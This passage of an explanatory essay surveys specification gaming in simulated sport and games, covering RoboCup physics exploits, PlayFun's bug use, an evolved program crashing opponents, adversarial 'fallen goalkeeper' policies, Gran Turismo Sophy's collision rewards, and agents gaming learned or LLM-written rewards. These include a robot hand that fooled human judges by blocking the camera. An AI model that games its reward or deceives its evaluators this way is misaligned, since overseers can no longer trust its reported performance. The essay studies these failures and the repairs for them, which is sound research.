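Losing the impossible movements seems to have done the team little harm. With the foul switched off, the 2019 team beat its 2018 version, the previous champion, by an average of 0.7 goals. Most of that margin may come from a new passing mode that only the 2019 team could use, which added about 0.68 goals in a separate test. If so, the repaired skills were roughly as good as the old ones. Silva's relearned get-up was 29 per cent faster than the version it replaced, but the old version was hand-tuned, and hand-tuned movements are easy to beat.

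RoboCup has also restricted a learned skill that did not depend on such a fault. In *Designing a Skilled Soccer Team for RoboCup*, Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023) trained a dribble that kept the ball between the robot's feet, where opponents could hardly reach it without committing a foul. The league responded in 2023 with a limit on holding the ball. FC Portugal retrained the dribble and won the competition again.

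RoboCup (2026) dropped the self-collision foul from its rules for a new simulator based on the physics engine MuJoCo, without explaining why in the rules. The new simulator may keep a robot's limbs apart, which would make the foul unnecessary, but the organisers also removed or merged many other rules that year, so the foul may have been cut as part of that wider revision. Unlike the 2019 rules, the new ones ban "unnatural behaviors that exploit weaknesses of the simulation" in their fair-play section, with disqualification as the penalty.

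Unlike the old foul, which covered only one exploit, this ban covers exploits that nobody has thought of yet. But someone has to notice the behaviour and judge it unnatural, and teams may disagree about what counts as unnatural. The ban also doesn't affect training unless a team turns it into a penalty or checks its robots before the tournament.

### Breaking the game itself

A player can also exploit faults in game software outside the physics simulation. PlayFun, the program that paused Tetris, also played ice hockey on the Nintendo console. *Specification Gaming Examples* says that when PlayFun was about to lose, it exploited a bug that made an opposing player disappear, forcing a draw. The source is a video that Murphy posted in 2014.

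PlayFun chooses button presses only to raise values in the console's memory, so nothing steers it away from bugs. Before each move, it tests many sequences of presses and discards those with poor results. A bug that needs an odd combination of presses might not appear in years of human play, but PlayFun can find it if just one of these tests triggers it.

Rewarding only wins doesn't prevent this kind of exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, in which students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move on an extremely distant square. The other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

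The move was legal and the network did win, so changing its score for winning would not have helped. Limiting the coordinates or replaying any game in which a program crashed would have helped.

Robot soccer has a similar weakness, since a team would gain from disabling its opponents' programs. Under the 2026 RoboCup rules, a match can restart if a player's program fails in the first 30 seconds, but play continues after any later failure. The rules also forbid jamming the simulator with excessive commands or tampering with the competition machines.

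### Repairing the simulator

Fixing the fault is the most thorough response because it removes the exploit regardless of the reward function. Lehman and colleagues also see a benefit in the exploits, which help researchers find hidden bugs. In one case they report, a simulated aircraft-landing system got a perfect score by causing an overflow, and this led to research on using evolution to test software.

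Accurate physics takes more computing, though. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps, and RoboCup's organisers had ignored self-collisions because their simulator couldn't handle them. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* (2001), which re-created Sims's work on ordinary PCs, warns of deficiencies in off-the-shelf engines, so buying an engine instead of writing one doesn't guarantee accurate physics either.

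Fixing one fault in a model can expose another. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the program found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

### Penalising impossible or violent movements

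If the engine can detect a fault but not prevent it, the designer can penalise it, as MacAlpine and colleagues did with collisions. Some skills caused collisions so rarely that a training run might miss them, so the team allowed less overlap in training than the match rules did, to leave a margin for error. Other skills caused so many that the search couldn't find a collision-free version close to the original, and the team had to start from a similar skill that had fewer.

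A penalty on effort is more general because designers don't have to list each fault. It lowers the reward for rapid twitching, but it does nothing against Sims's falling towers, which barely use their joints, and may favour them over creatures that walk. Like any per-step penalty, it can also make falling early the best policy if a fall ends the episode.

Penalising the load on the joints might discourage diving, because a dive ends in a hard landing. But the physics engine has to calculate that load. If its contact forces are wrong, the penalty will be too, and the agent may learn to land in ways that the engine doesn't register as hard.

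### Varying the physics

Designers can also use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical properties, such as friction or the robot's mass, between episodes. The agent then learns from its average return over many slightly different simulations, so an exploit that works in only some of them brings less reward on average.

Suppose a trick kick sends the ball 25 metres in a fraction q of these worlds and 5 metres in the rest, while an ordinary kick always sends it 18 metres. The trick is better on average only if

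25q + 5(1 − q) > 18

which means that it has to work in more than 65 per cent of the worlds. A trick that depends on one exact value of friction will fail this test. A kick that passes one leg through the other will pass it, because the legs are no more solid when the friction changes. Randomisation protects against faults in the properties that the designer varies, and leaves the others alone.

However, a policy that has to work on both slippery and sticky ground may be more cautious on each than a policy trained only for that surface, and it usually needs more training.

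### Copying real movements

Training an agent partly to imitate recordings of people encourages it to stay close to movements that a real body can make. For example, legs in the recordings don't pass through each other. But the designer has to adapt the recordings to a robot with different proportions, and close imitation can rule out a good movement that no person uses.

The protection depends on who provides the example. In 2019, MacAlpine's team also presented a method for learning a skill from a single demonstration by an opponent's robot, using only that robot's joint angles. If the opponent's kick sends one leg through the other, a robot that follows those angles closely will copy the exploit.

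Abreu and colleagues use a looser guide for walking and dribbling, a simple pattern of lifting each foot in turn that the agent learns to adjust. They also add a training term that encourages the robot's left and right sides to behave alike. This makes the movements look more human without tying them to a recording, but it doesn't forbid any particular impossible movement.

### Trying the policy on a real robot

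Sim-to-real transfer exposes false physics because a real floor doesn't add energy to a robot's movements. DeepMind's *OP3 Soccer Team* trained a humanoid robot in simulation to play one-against-one soccer. The researchers say that fast control, randomised physics and disturbances during training let the policy transfer well to the physical robot. In their experiments, the robot walked 156 per cent faster than a scripted baseline and took 63 per cent less time to get up.

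They also used two set pieces to measure the gap between simulated and real performance. That gap is more useful than the speed to a designer worried about exploits, because a skill that relied on a simulator fault should get much worse on the robot. A large gap doesn't prove an exploit, since worn motors or delayed sensor readings could also make the robot perform worse. The test also requires a robot, which violent movements may break, so it can't help designers who work only in simulation.

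Those designers can rerun the finished policy in the same simulator with a smaller time step. In the spring example, halving the step cuts the energy of the fastest twitch after one second from 51 times its original value to about 7 times, but hardly changes an ordinary stroke. If an agent is much slower in the rerun, some of its original speed probably came from numerical errors. The rerun won't reveal legs that pass through each other, since they do so at any step size, but a test in a second physics engine that handles self-collisions would.

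## Exploiting the rules and the opponent

An agent can win in a way nobody expected even when the physics works and the reward counts only wins. It may have found a loophole or a good tactic that its designer hadn't thought of. One way to tell is to show the designer the behaviour and ask what they would change. If they would change the rules, the reward or the opponent, the agent has exploited a fault, and the designer knows what to repair. If they would change nothing, the behaviour is a tactic, even if it looks odd.

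### Kicking the ball out of play

*Specification Gaming Examples* describes an attacker in Google Research Football who was supposed to score against a lone goalkeeper but kicked the ball out of bounds instead. As the only player on the other team, the goalkeeper had to leave the goal to throw the ball in, which gave the attacker a clear shot.

The trick yields more reward than a direct shot when the keeper is hard to beat. Suppose the throw-in delays the goal by 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.993, the delayed goal counts for 70 per cent as much as an immediate one. If the attacker scores in the open goal nine times out of ten, the trick yields an average of 0.63 times the reward for an immediate goal. That is more than a direct shot yields for any attacker who beats the keeper less than 63 per cent of the time.

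A designer who saw this would probably change the drill and keep the reward, because they still want goals. The throw-in rule works as intended only when a team has someone other than the keeper to take the throw. The trick stops working in a full match because the team has other players who can take it.

The evidence for this case is weak. The list credits Michael Cohen with the example and gives its source as a presentation of Google Research Football at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. The paper by Kurach and colleagues doesn't contain it. None of the paper's standard drills has one attacker facing only a keeper, and by default the drills end when the ball leaves the pitch, so the trick would earn nothing. The presenters may have used an earlier version or a drill of their own.

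The paper does report a different exploit. Agents could at first switch control to another player while defending, and they tended to use this action to hand players back to the scripted rules that move the rest of the team. Kurach and colleagues removed the action. Switching players isn't cheating in itself, since people do it when they play console soccer, but it lets a script do some of the defending that the agent is supposed to learn.

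### An offside trap

At the 1998 RoboCup, Darwin United, the team that Andre and Teller evolved by genetic programming, used an offside trap to draw with the much stronger team that won its group. The tactic was a surprise, but not one that needs fixing. Roughly speaking, an attacker is offside if they are closer to the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball. Defenders can set a trap by moving upfield together just before the pass. Darwin United also won one match and lost one, and 17 teams finished above it.

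The trap evolved in matches against the 1997 champions, so it may have started as a way to exploit that team's habits. But it also worked against a team that Darwin United hadn't trained against, as a real tactic would, although one draw isn't much evidence. The rules allow the trap and human teams use it, so a designer would have no reason to change anything.

Andre and Teller describe their team's play as "non-human style". That description fits the team's positioning better than it fits the trap. The evolved players didn't keep to positions as human teams do. Andre and Teller left open whether this was a flaw in how evolution makes soccer players or in how people think about soccer.

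### A goalkeeper that wins by falling over

An agent that wins only because its opponent plays badly is harder to judge. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) set out to train such agents. The opponents, called victims, were simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy and trained a new agent, the adversary, against it for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw.

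One game is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper, and another has a runner trying to get past a blocker to a finish line. The adversaries in both games never stand up. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes a goalkeeper that drops to the ground and wiggles its legs, while the kicker does a sideways dance and falls over.

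The fallen blocker doesn't touch the runner either. To find out how it wins, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner, replacing its observations of the blocker's position with a fixed value, as if the blocker were still at a typical starting point. They also retrained the runner against both the adversary and a normal blocker, choosing one at random for each episode. The table shows how often each runner lost.

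| Runner | Lost to the normal blocker | Lost to the fallen blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained | 57% | about 10% |

A runner that can't see its opponent does worse against the normal blocker, as expected, but it almost always beats the fallen blocker. The fallen blocker therefore beats a runner that can see it because its posture leads the runner's policy to choose bad actions.

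Freezing the victim's policy makes this possible. The next state of the game is given by a function that Gleave and colleagues write as T(s, a, aᵥ), where s is the current state, a is the adversary's action and aᵥ is the victim's action. If the victim's policy never changes, aᵥ depends only on the state and chance, so the adversary faces a one-player task in which the victim is part of the environment. Training can then find a weakness in the victim the same way it finds a fault in the physics engine. Daniel Filan, introducing an interview with Gleave on the podcast AXRP (2020), described this as exploiting a "bug" in the opponent.

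The victims were vulnerable even though they had trained through self-play, which is often used to approximate a Nash equilibrium strategy. No adversary can exploit a player who follows such a strategy in a zero-sum game. The victims had practised only against earlier versions of their training partners, and the activity inside their networks was very different when they faced an adversary than when they faced a normal opponent.

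Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of the time in the blocking game. But they won as often as 30 to 50 per cent of the time in the penalty shoot-out, so some kickers missed often even when the goalkeeper wasn't trying to stop them, which makes the adversary's wins as a goalkeeper less impressive.

In a sumo game, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of matches while trying to tackle it. The adversaries for two other victims won only 62 and 45 per cent of the time, less than normal opponents did. Bansal and colleagues had originally counted a match as a draw if a player fell before the opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues changed this rule to give the win to whoever was still standing, so an adversary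 could win by making its opponent fall without touching it.

Retraining protected the runner against the adversarial blocker it had practised against, but made it slightly worse against a normal blocker. A runner retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker. When Gleave and colleagues attacked the retrained runners again, the new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, but they did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) takes this as a sign that the retrained runners were meaningfully more robust. Tripping a runner is also closer to blocking than confusing one from a distance is.

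Later attacks work even better. In *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), the best method won 89 per cent of penalty shoot-outs, compared with 80 per cent for the best earlier method.

Whether the fallen goalkeeper is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Gleave and colleagues wanted to expose weaknesses in the kicker, so for them it was a success. The goalkeeper's behavior is useful only against kickers that fall over when they observe it. A designer who wanted a capable goalkeeper would have to change the opponent, because the reward for winning is already correct.

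### Racing and its unwritten rules

Racing drivers also have to follow rules that nobody has written down precisely. Some contact between cars is acceptable, and stewards, the sport's referees, decide from context which driver was to blame and whether to impose a penalty. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, had to turn these rules into a reward for Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony AI's agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport.

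The main reward is the distance gained along the centre line of the track, which wasn't enough on its own to make the agent try to win. The agent learned to follow behind a fast opponent, which earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on any car between 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind. They set an equal penalty for losing ground so that the agent couldn't profit from repeatedly falling back and catching up.

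Cutting a corner also gains distance. The agent earns no progress reward while off the course, and it receives a penalty proportional to the time it spends there times the square of its speed. Agents trained without this penalty went out of bounds much more often and, perhaps surprisingly, were also slower.

On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 kilometres per hour, squaring the speed would have produced enormous penalties, so the researchers used the unsquared speed. They doubled the penalty in two chicanes (tight sequences of bends) that were especially easy to cut, and switched off the passing bonus there because an agent could otherwise have earned it by cutting the corner.

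Another term penalises contact with walls. Wurman and colleagues say only that it helps the agent learn to avoid them. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) uses its own version to discourage the agent from bouncing off barriers to change direction quickly.

Collisions with other cars were the hardest part. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the team first penalised every collision, whoever caused it. The agent sometimes braked near opponents or gave way to them. When the team made the penalty very large as a demonstration, the agent pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove round alone.

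The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The game records collisions but not who caused them, and the team had too few labelled examples to train a program to decide. They wrote several versions of the rules by hand, based on conversations with stewards, but the agent always found a way to hit opponents without a penalty. In a test against expert drivers just over a week before a public race in July 2021, the agents pushed cars out of the way and blocked aggressively. The feedback was that officials would disqualify the agents from the race.

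The team solved this by combining the two approaches. The agent received a small penalty for every collision, regardless of fault. If it hit a car from behind, it received a further penalty that grew with the square of the difference in speed. At Sarthe, where raising the general penalty had made the agent very timid, the team added a third penalty for collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

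A penalty for every collision can work for a skilled driver and fail for a clumsy one. Suppose that getting past a car is worth 1, whether the agent pushes it aside or overtakes cleanly. Pushing always causes contact, and an attempt to overtake cleanly causes contact with probability c. If each contact carries a penalty of P, a value of P between 1 and 1/c deters pushing without deterring clean overtaking. That range is 1 to 1.25 for a clumsy driver with c = 0.8, and 1 to 20 for a skilled driver with c = 0.05. This fits Sony AI's explanation that the general penalty stopped making the agent timid partly because the agent had become better at driving near other cars.

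The agents lost the July event to four top human drivers by 86 points to 70. They received two collision infractions and one warning, while the humans received one infraction. After further changes to training, the agents won a rematch in October by 104 to 52. The stewards still penalised them twice for excessive contact at Sarthe, and gave the humans one penalty and two warnings. These are too few races to establish a foul rate, but the agents were plainly no longer winning by ramming other cars.

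They also drove in surprising ways that nobody wanted to change. Igor Fraga, a champion Gran Turismo driver, said the agent took a line through corners that human drivers had never realised was possible, carrying more speed in without losing it on the way out. Emily Jones, another top driver, said she had learned from the agent's lines.

Later Gran Turismo projects use similar rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the reward for the baseline version of Sophy includes both a constant penalty for contact and a complex one intended to determine fault. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives default weights of 1.0 for progress, 0.5 for overtaking and −0.5 for collisions, and adjusts the last two to make the car more aggressive or more timid.

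### An own goal worth scoring

Human players exploit rules too. In January 1994, Barbados played Grenada in a qualifying match for the Caribbean Cup and needed to win by two goals to advance. Drawn matches went to sudden-death extra time, in which a goal counted double (RSSSF, *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994*). The same rule had already turned Grenada's 1–0 win over Puerto Rico into a 2–0 win.

Barbados led 2–1 with about three minutes left but needed to win by two goals. Its players deliberately scored an own goal to make it 2–2 and force extra time, where a single goal would give them that margin. Grenada could now qualify by scoring at either end, since losing by one goal was good enough, so Barbados spent the last minutes defending both goals. It held out, scored in extra time and qualified.

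The own goal made sense. Suppose each team scores once every 45 minutes on average. Barbados then had about a 6 per cent chance of scoring again in the last three minutes, but about a 37 per cent chance of scoring first in 30 minutes of extra time. The own goal was the better choice as long as Barbados had at least an 18 per cent chance of reaching extra time.

According to *Was Zidane honest or well-informed?* (2017), FIFA didn't punish Barbados, because the team had followed the rules. *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?* (2017) defends the decision on the grounds that the players sought the best outcome under those rules and no third team suffered. The group's results support the second point, since Puerto Rico would have been eliminated either way. The organisers dropped the double-goal rule after the tournament. By the designer's test, the fault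 was in the rules, which rewarded what the players did.

Officials have judged other cases more harshly. Kendall and Lenten's *When Sports Rules Go Awry* surveys sports rules with unintended consequences. In an article about the survey, Kendall cites eight badminton players who were disqualified from the 2012 Olympics for not trying their best in the early rounds. If the tournament's design made losing worthwhile, those players were also responding to a badly designed reward. Officials may have been harsher in this case because badminton had a rule requiring effort.

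### Problems with asking the designer

These verdicts depend on opinions formed after the event, which can be wrong or self-serving. A designer whose agent has just won a tournament has a reason to call its trick a clever tactic, while the losing team has a reason to call it a hack. Either side can adjust its account of what the task was meant to be. Defining bad play in advance helps, but nobody would have thought to forbid a goalkeeper from lying down and wiggling its legs.

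A designer may also reject good play because it looks unfamiliar. Someone who had insisted on human positions for Darwin United, or on the usual racing lines for Sophy, might have trained a weaker agent and never found out. A designer who judged by results would avoid this mistake but would have approved the fallen goalkeeper, which won most of its matches. Watching the agent play several different opponents is more informative than judging by appearance or results, because a good tactic should still work when the opponent changes.

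Another objection is that designers can only judge what they notice. Gleave points out that the adversaries don't look challenging to humans, and that such failures would be hard to find by hand. Bansal and colleagues' humanoids had done well against a range of normal opponents, so their ordinary matches would have given no one a reason to change them.

Finally, people change rules for reasons other than faults. RoboCup limited holding the ball after a dribble that was very hard to defend against. A league may reasonably want closer matches, but its decision doesn't show that the team cheated. The test works best when the designer also has to say what the agent failed to do that they wanted. This is easy for the throw-in trick, because the agent never learned to beat a goalkeeper.

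### Varying the opponents

If an agent exploits one opponent, the obvious response is to train it against several. Gleave and colleagues' results give an idea of how varied the pool has to be. Suppose a blocker meets the original runner in a fraction f of its matches and the masked runner in the rest. Falling over is better than ordinary blocking if

86f + 1(1 − f) > 47f + 78(1 − f)

which requires f to be above 66 per cent. With an even mix, falling over wins only about 44 per cent of matches and ordinary blocking wins about 63 per cent. However, this assumes that the blocker must use the same approach every time. If it can tell the two runners apart, it can learn to fall over for one and block the other.

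The choice of opponents matters as well as their number. Sony AI trained five agents from scratch against each of three pools and tested them in four-against-four races at Sarthe:

- Agents that had met only the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions and scored moderately, because those drivers were too alike.
- Agents that had met accident-prone opponents learned to stay away from other cars and weren't competitive.
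- Agents that had met a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents did best on both scores and collisions.

Plain self-play wasn't suitable either. A human may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only against copies of itself will run into the back of the human's car and get a penalty. The researchers chose the pool of opponents by hand, which takes judgement and has to be repeated when the agent improves.

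League training automates some of this work. The main agent has to play every agent in a growing pool, which includes past versions and agents trained to beat the current best one. Gleave and colleagues suggest a version in which new agents continually join the pool and each trains against a fixed opponent for a long time, which would repeat their attack and retraining many times. They didn't test it, and their single round of retraining suggests that each repair may leave room for another adversary. League training also takes far more computation than training one agent.

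### Referees and whole matches

Another response is to put a referee in the simulator, as RoboCup did for self-collisions. This works well when the rule is clear. Wurman and colleagues used the game's own off-course check, which counted a car as off course when three or more tyres were out of bounds. Designers can still choose how strict the rule is, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* counts a car as off the track as soon as any tyre leaves it.

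An automatic referee is less reliable for rules about blame or intent, because its rulings are a proxy for what a human referee would decide. Sony AI's handwritten fault rules failed for this reason. Human referees can judge context, but they can't watch millions of training steps. Wurman and colleagues brought in human judges at the end. They used lap times, collisions and skill tests to narrow thousands of saved policies to a few, and a committee then reviewed the results and videos and picked the most competitive and best-behaved ones. These candidates then raced against each other and against test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final choice. This process can reject policies that drive unfairly, but it still depends on training to produce at least one that drives cleanly.

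Training on whole matches removes exploits that depend on a drill's artificial conditions, such as the missing teammate in the throw-in trick, but it also makes important situations rare. In racing, a car can use another's slipstream to pass only when it is close behind on a long straight, which may happen a few times in a race or not at all. If the car ahead always keeps right, the agent learns to pass only on the left.

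Wurman and colleagues therefore mixed the two. At Sarthe, they trained the agent on five full-track scenarios, with zero to seven opponents nearby, and three drills: the start, slipstream passing and the final chicane. They varied the positions and opponents in each, and used simple scripted drivers to make sure the agent met cars on both sides of the track. All the scenarios stayed in use throughout training, so a habit that worked only in one drill would have reduced the agent's reward in the others. The agent still tended to lose skills when its training data included too few examples of a scenario, so the researchers had to give each scenario a fixed share of every batch.

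Soccer drills also take much less training than full matches. Kurach and colleagues' agents solved the empty-goal drills within a million steps and began to make progress on the harder drills after 5 to 50 million, but they needed 500 million to beat the hard opponent in a full match. A designer with little computing power will probably have to use drills, but can at least give the goalkeeper a teammate to take the throw-ins.

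## Rewards learned from human judgements or written by language models

Sony AI's team never managed to write a complete rule for which driver causes a collision, although stewards routinely decide such cases. People can often recognise good play without being able to express it as a formula. Designers can instead train a model on people's judgements and use its output as the reward, or describe the task in words and have a language model write the reward code. Both methods save the designer from writing the reward by hand, but the agent still trains on a proxy that it can exploit.

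### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the score. Their method uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model that predicts a reward for each step. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy plays, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the model predicts.
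2. The system picks pairs of clips from that play, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or says they can't tell.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the person's choices.

People compare whole clips, but the model has to give a number to every step. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over clip 1 and clip 2. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

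P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Two options with equal totals each have a 50 per cent predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Training minimises −log of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so confident wrong predictions are penalised most heavily. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which stops a few mistaken answers from distorting the model.

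If the model adds 0.01 to the reward at every step, the formula's predictions don't change, because the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount. But in a game that can end early, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the game, and a negative one rewards it for ending the game quickly. Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from the agent because endings give away information about the task, and this also avoided the problem.

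In the Atari experiments, contractors played each game for five minutes and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. The agents learned from about 5,500 comparisons per game. In the racing game Enduro, the contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, which in effect added a shaping reward. The resulting agent did better than one trained on the real score.

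### A Pong agent that only rallied

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

The problem was the choice of clips. Human error played no part, because the judge in this test was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points. The clips came from an untrained policy, which presumably lost many points and won few. Such clips can teach a model that missing the ball is bad, but they contain little evidence that winning a point is better than continuing the rally. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) adds that the model has to estimate rewards for situations that nobody has judged, and its estimates may be too high.

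Even a small error in a learned reward model can cause reward hacking, although nobody wrote the reward by hand. Suppose the model predicts 0.01 for each step of a rally, 0 for each of the 20 steps between points, and nothing extra for winning a point. By winning a point, the agent would lose 0.2 in reward and gain nothing, so the best policy is to keep the rally going forever.

Collecting comparisons throughout training fixes the fault because the clips then show the agent's current behaviour. Once the agent has learned to rally, some pairs will compare a rally with a point that it happened to win. The judge prefers the point, and the model raises its reward for scoring until it exceeds the reward for rallying. This works only if the agent sometimes wins a point, because two clips of the same rally are a tie, from which the model learns nothing about scoring.

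In their main Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons at the start and the rest during training. They collected comparisons at half the original rate after 5 million frames and at a tenth of it after 45 million. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would have enough influence.

### Faults in later Atari reward models

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games and gave the agents recordings of expert play to start from. They then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

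*Specification Gaming Examples* describes flaws that agents found in the reward models for three games. The model for Hero rewarded shots that barely missed a spider. The other two rewarded behavior that only seemed to lead to a goal, which was picking up a key in Montezuma's Revenge and capturing a suspect in Private Eye.

The clips help to explain these faults, because each was 25 steps long and the formula uses only a clip's total reward. If the model gives the reward for a key three steps too early, the total is the same for most clips, so the comparisons barely reveal the error. An agent can then take those three steps, collect the reward, back away and repeat. Ibarz and colleagues also blame imprecisely timed rewards. A soccer model with this fault might reward shots that nearly go in.

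Lasting reward hacking appeared only when the reward model was frozen. When judges kept comparing behaviours, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but judges could mark down the new behaviour once it became common.

Continued comparisons help less if the judges prefer the wrong behavior. In Pong and Breakout, the human judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. This preference resembles the touch bonus that made a soccer robot vibrate, except that it came from people's choices. The judges probably favored hits partly because they compared 1.7-second clips, most of which contain no point, so a hit is the best thing they can see. More human comparisons did improve the Pong agent, but they can't remove a preference that the judges hold consistently.

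Agents can also fool their judges. In an example from Christiano and colleagues on Krakovna's list, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

Comparisons also say little about how much better one outcome is than another. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a judge who compares rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as one who compares 10 and 100. Suppose soccer judges prefer a clip with one touch to a clip with none 95 per cent of the time, and a clip with a goal to a clip with one touch 95 per cent of the time. Each preference implies a lead of

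ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9

so the model values a touch at 2.9 and a goal at 5.9. A goal is then worth only two touches, and an agent can beat it with three. The judges may think a goal is worth a hundred touches, but the formula measures how consistently they choose, not how much they care. Showing them many touches against one goal would correct the model, but this needs longer clips, which take longer to judge.

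Later researchers kept the basic formula. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses it too, and warns that the model may infer people's preferences incorrectly because it doesn't account for systematic bias in their answers.

### Language models that write reward code

A language model can write a reward as ordinary program code, which a designer can read and edit. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built a widely copied system of this kind around GPT-4:

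1. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
3. A separate measure, which the researchers call the fitness function, scores the trained policies, and the system keeps the candidate with the best score.
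4. The language model reads how that score and each part of the winning reward changed during training. It then writes 16 revised candidates, for example by changing a weight or adding a term.

The researchers ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. On one group of tasks, average performance fell by 28.6 per cent when the language model saw only the fitness scores, without the training statistics. From such statistics, a designer or a language model could see that an agent earns nearly all its reward from touches and none from goals.

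Ma and colleagues used the fitness functions that came with the benchmarks both to choose rewards and to report the results. They acknowledge that such a measure may not match what people want. They also taught a simulated humanoid to run using written human comments in place of the training statistics. It ran a little more slowly than the agent trained with the best original Eureka reward, but its gait was safer and more stable, as requested in the comments, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

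Newer versions change how the search works. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists tree search and agents that inspect source code among the refinements, but notes that the language model usually has to work out which incentive caused a failure. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra in a smaller Eureka-style loop, with two rounds of two candidates each. The language model compared the candidates itself, using the training statistics and task results, instead of following a fixed selection rule.

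### Automatic reward design for racing

Published sports examples are scarce. Designers of simulated soccer players still commonly present their rewards as lists of terms and weights, as in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026). No known study applies a Eureka-style loop to soccer, a football simulator or a racket sport. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, written partly by members of the Sony AI team that developed Gran Turismo Sophy, is a detailed study of such a loop in racing.

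The researchers gave the system the instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", but no fitness function. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, a filter kept five, and the system trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1, which can process images, then compared every pair of agents using video and driving data. The system ranked the agents from these comparisons with the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues used. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round.

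The researchers also tested a version that wrote one reward per round, with human comments but no selection, and a version that replaced the human comments with a language model's. They ran each version ten times. The final agents started last in four-lap races against 19 built-in drivers. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five Sophy agents.

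| Version | Valid agents | Agents that placed better than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five trained rewards per round, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The versions in the top and bottom rows used the same automatic judge to choose the winners, so the human comments probably explain why one produced ten valid agents and the other three. Human comments led to eight valid agents even without any selection between candidates.

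The judge still agreed with people familiar with the game 74 per cent of the time, nearly as often as those people agreed with one another (79 per cent). With video alone, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time. It saw at most the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever was shorter, so it would have missed anything an agent did only later in the race.

The filter checked how well each new reward agreed with the judge's earlier choices. It needed around 100 comparisons to predict those choices clearly better than chance, but each search collected only ten per round. The researchers conclude that the filter probably contributed little.

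Some agents gained an unfair advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, so the researchers included time off the course in their test. They don't call the shortcuts reward hacking or say how often they happened, which version of the system produced them, or how much reward those agents earned. The case is therefore a likely but undocumented example of reward hacking through generated code.

The weights seem a more likely cause than a missing penalty. All 200 rewards the researchers examined from the version with human comments and selection rewarded progress and penalised both collisions and leaving the track. By changing only the weights, the researchers could make nearly all the generated rewards agree almost perfectly with the best one. They retrained agents for two weaker runs with adjusted weights, and one agent finished higher but collided more.

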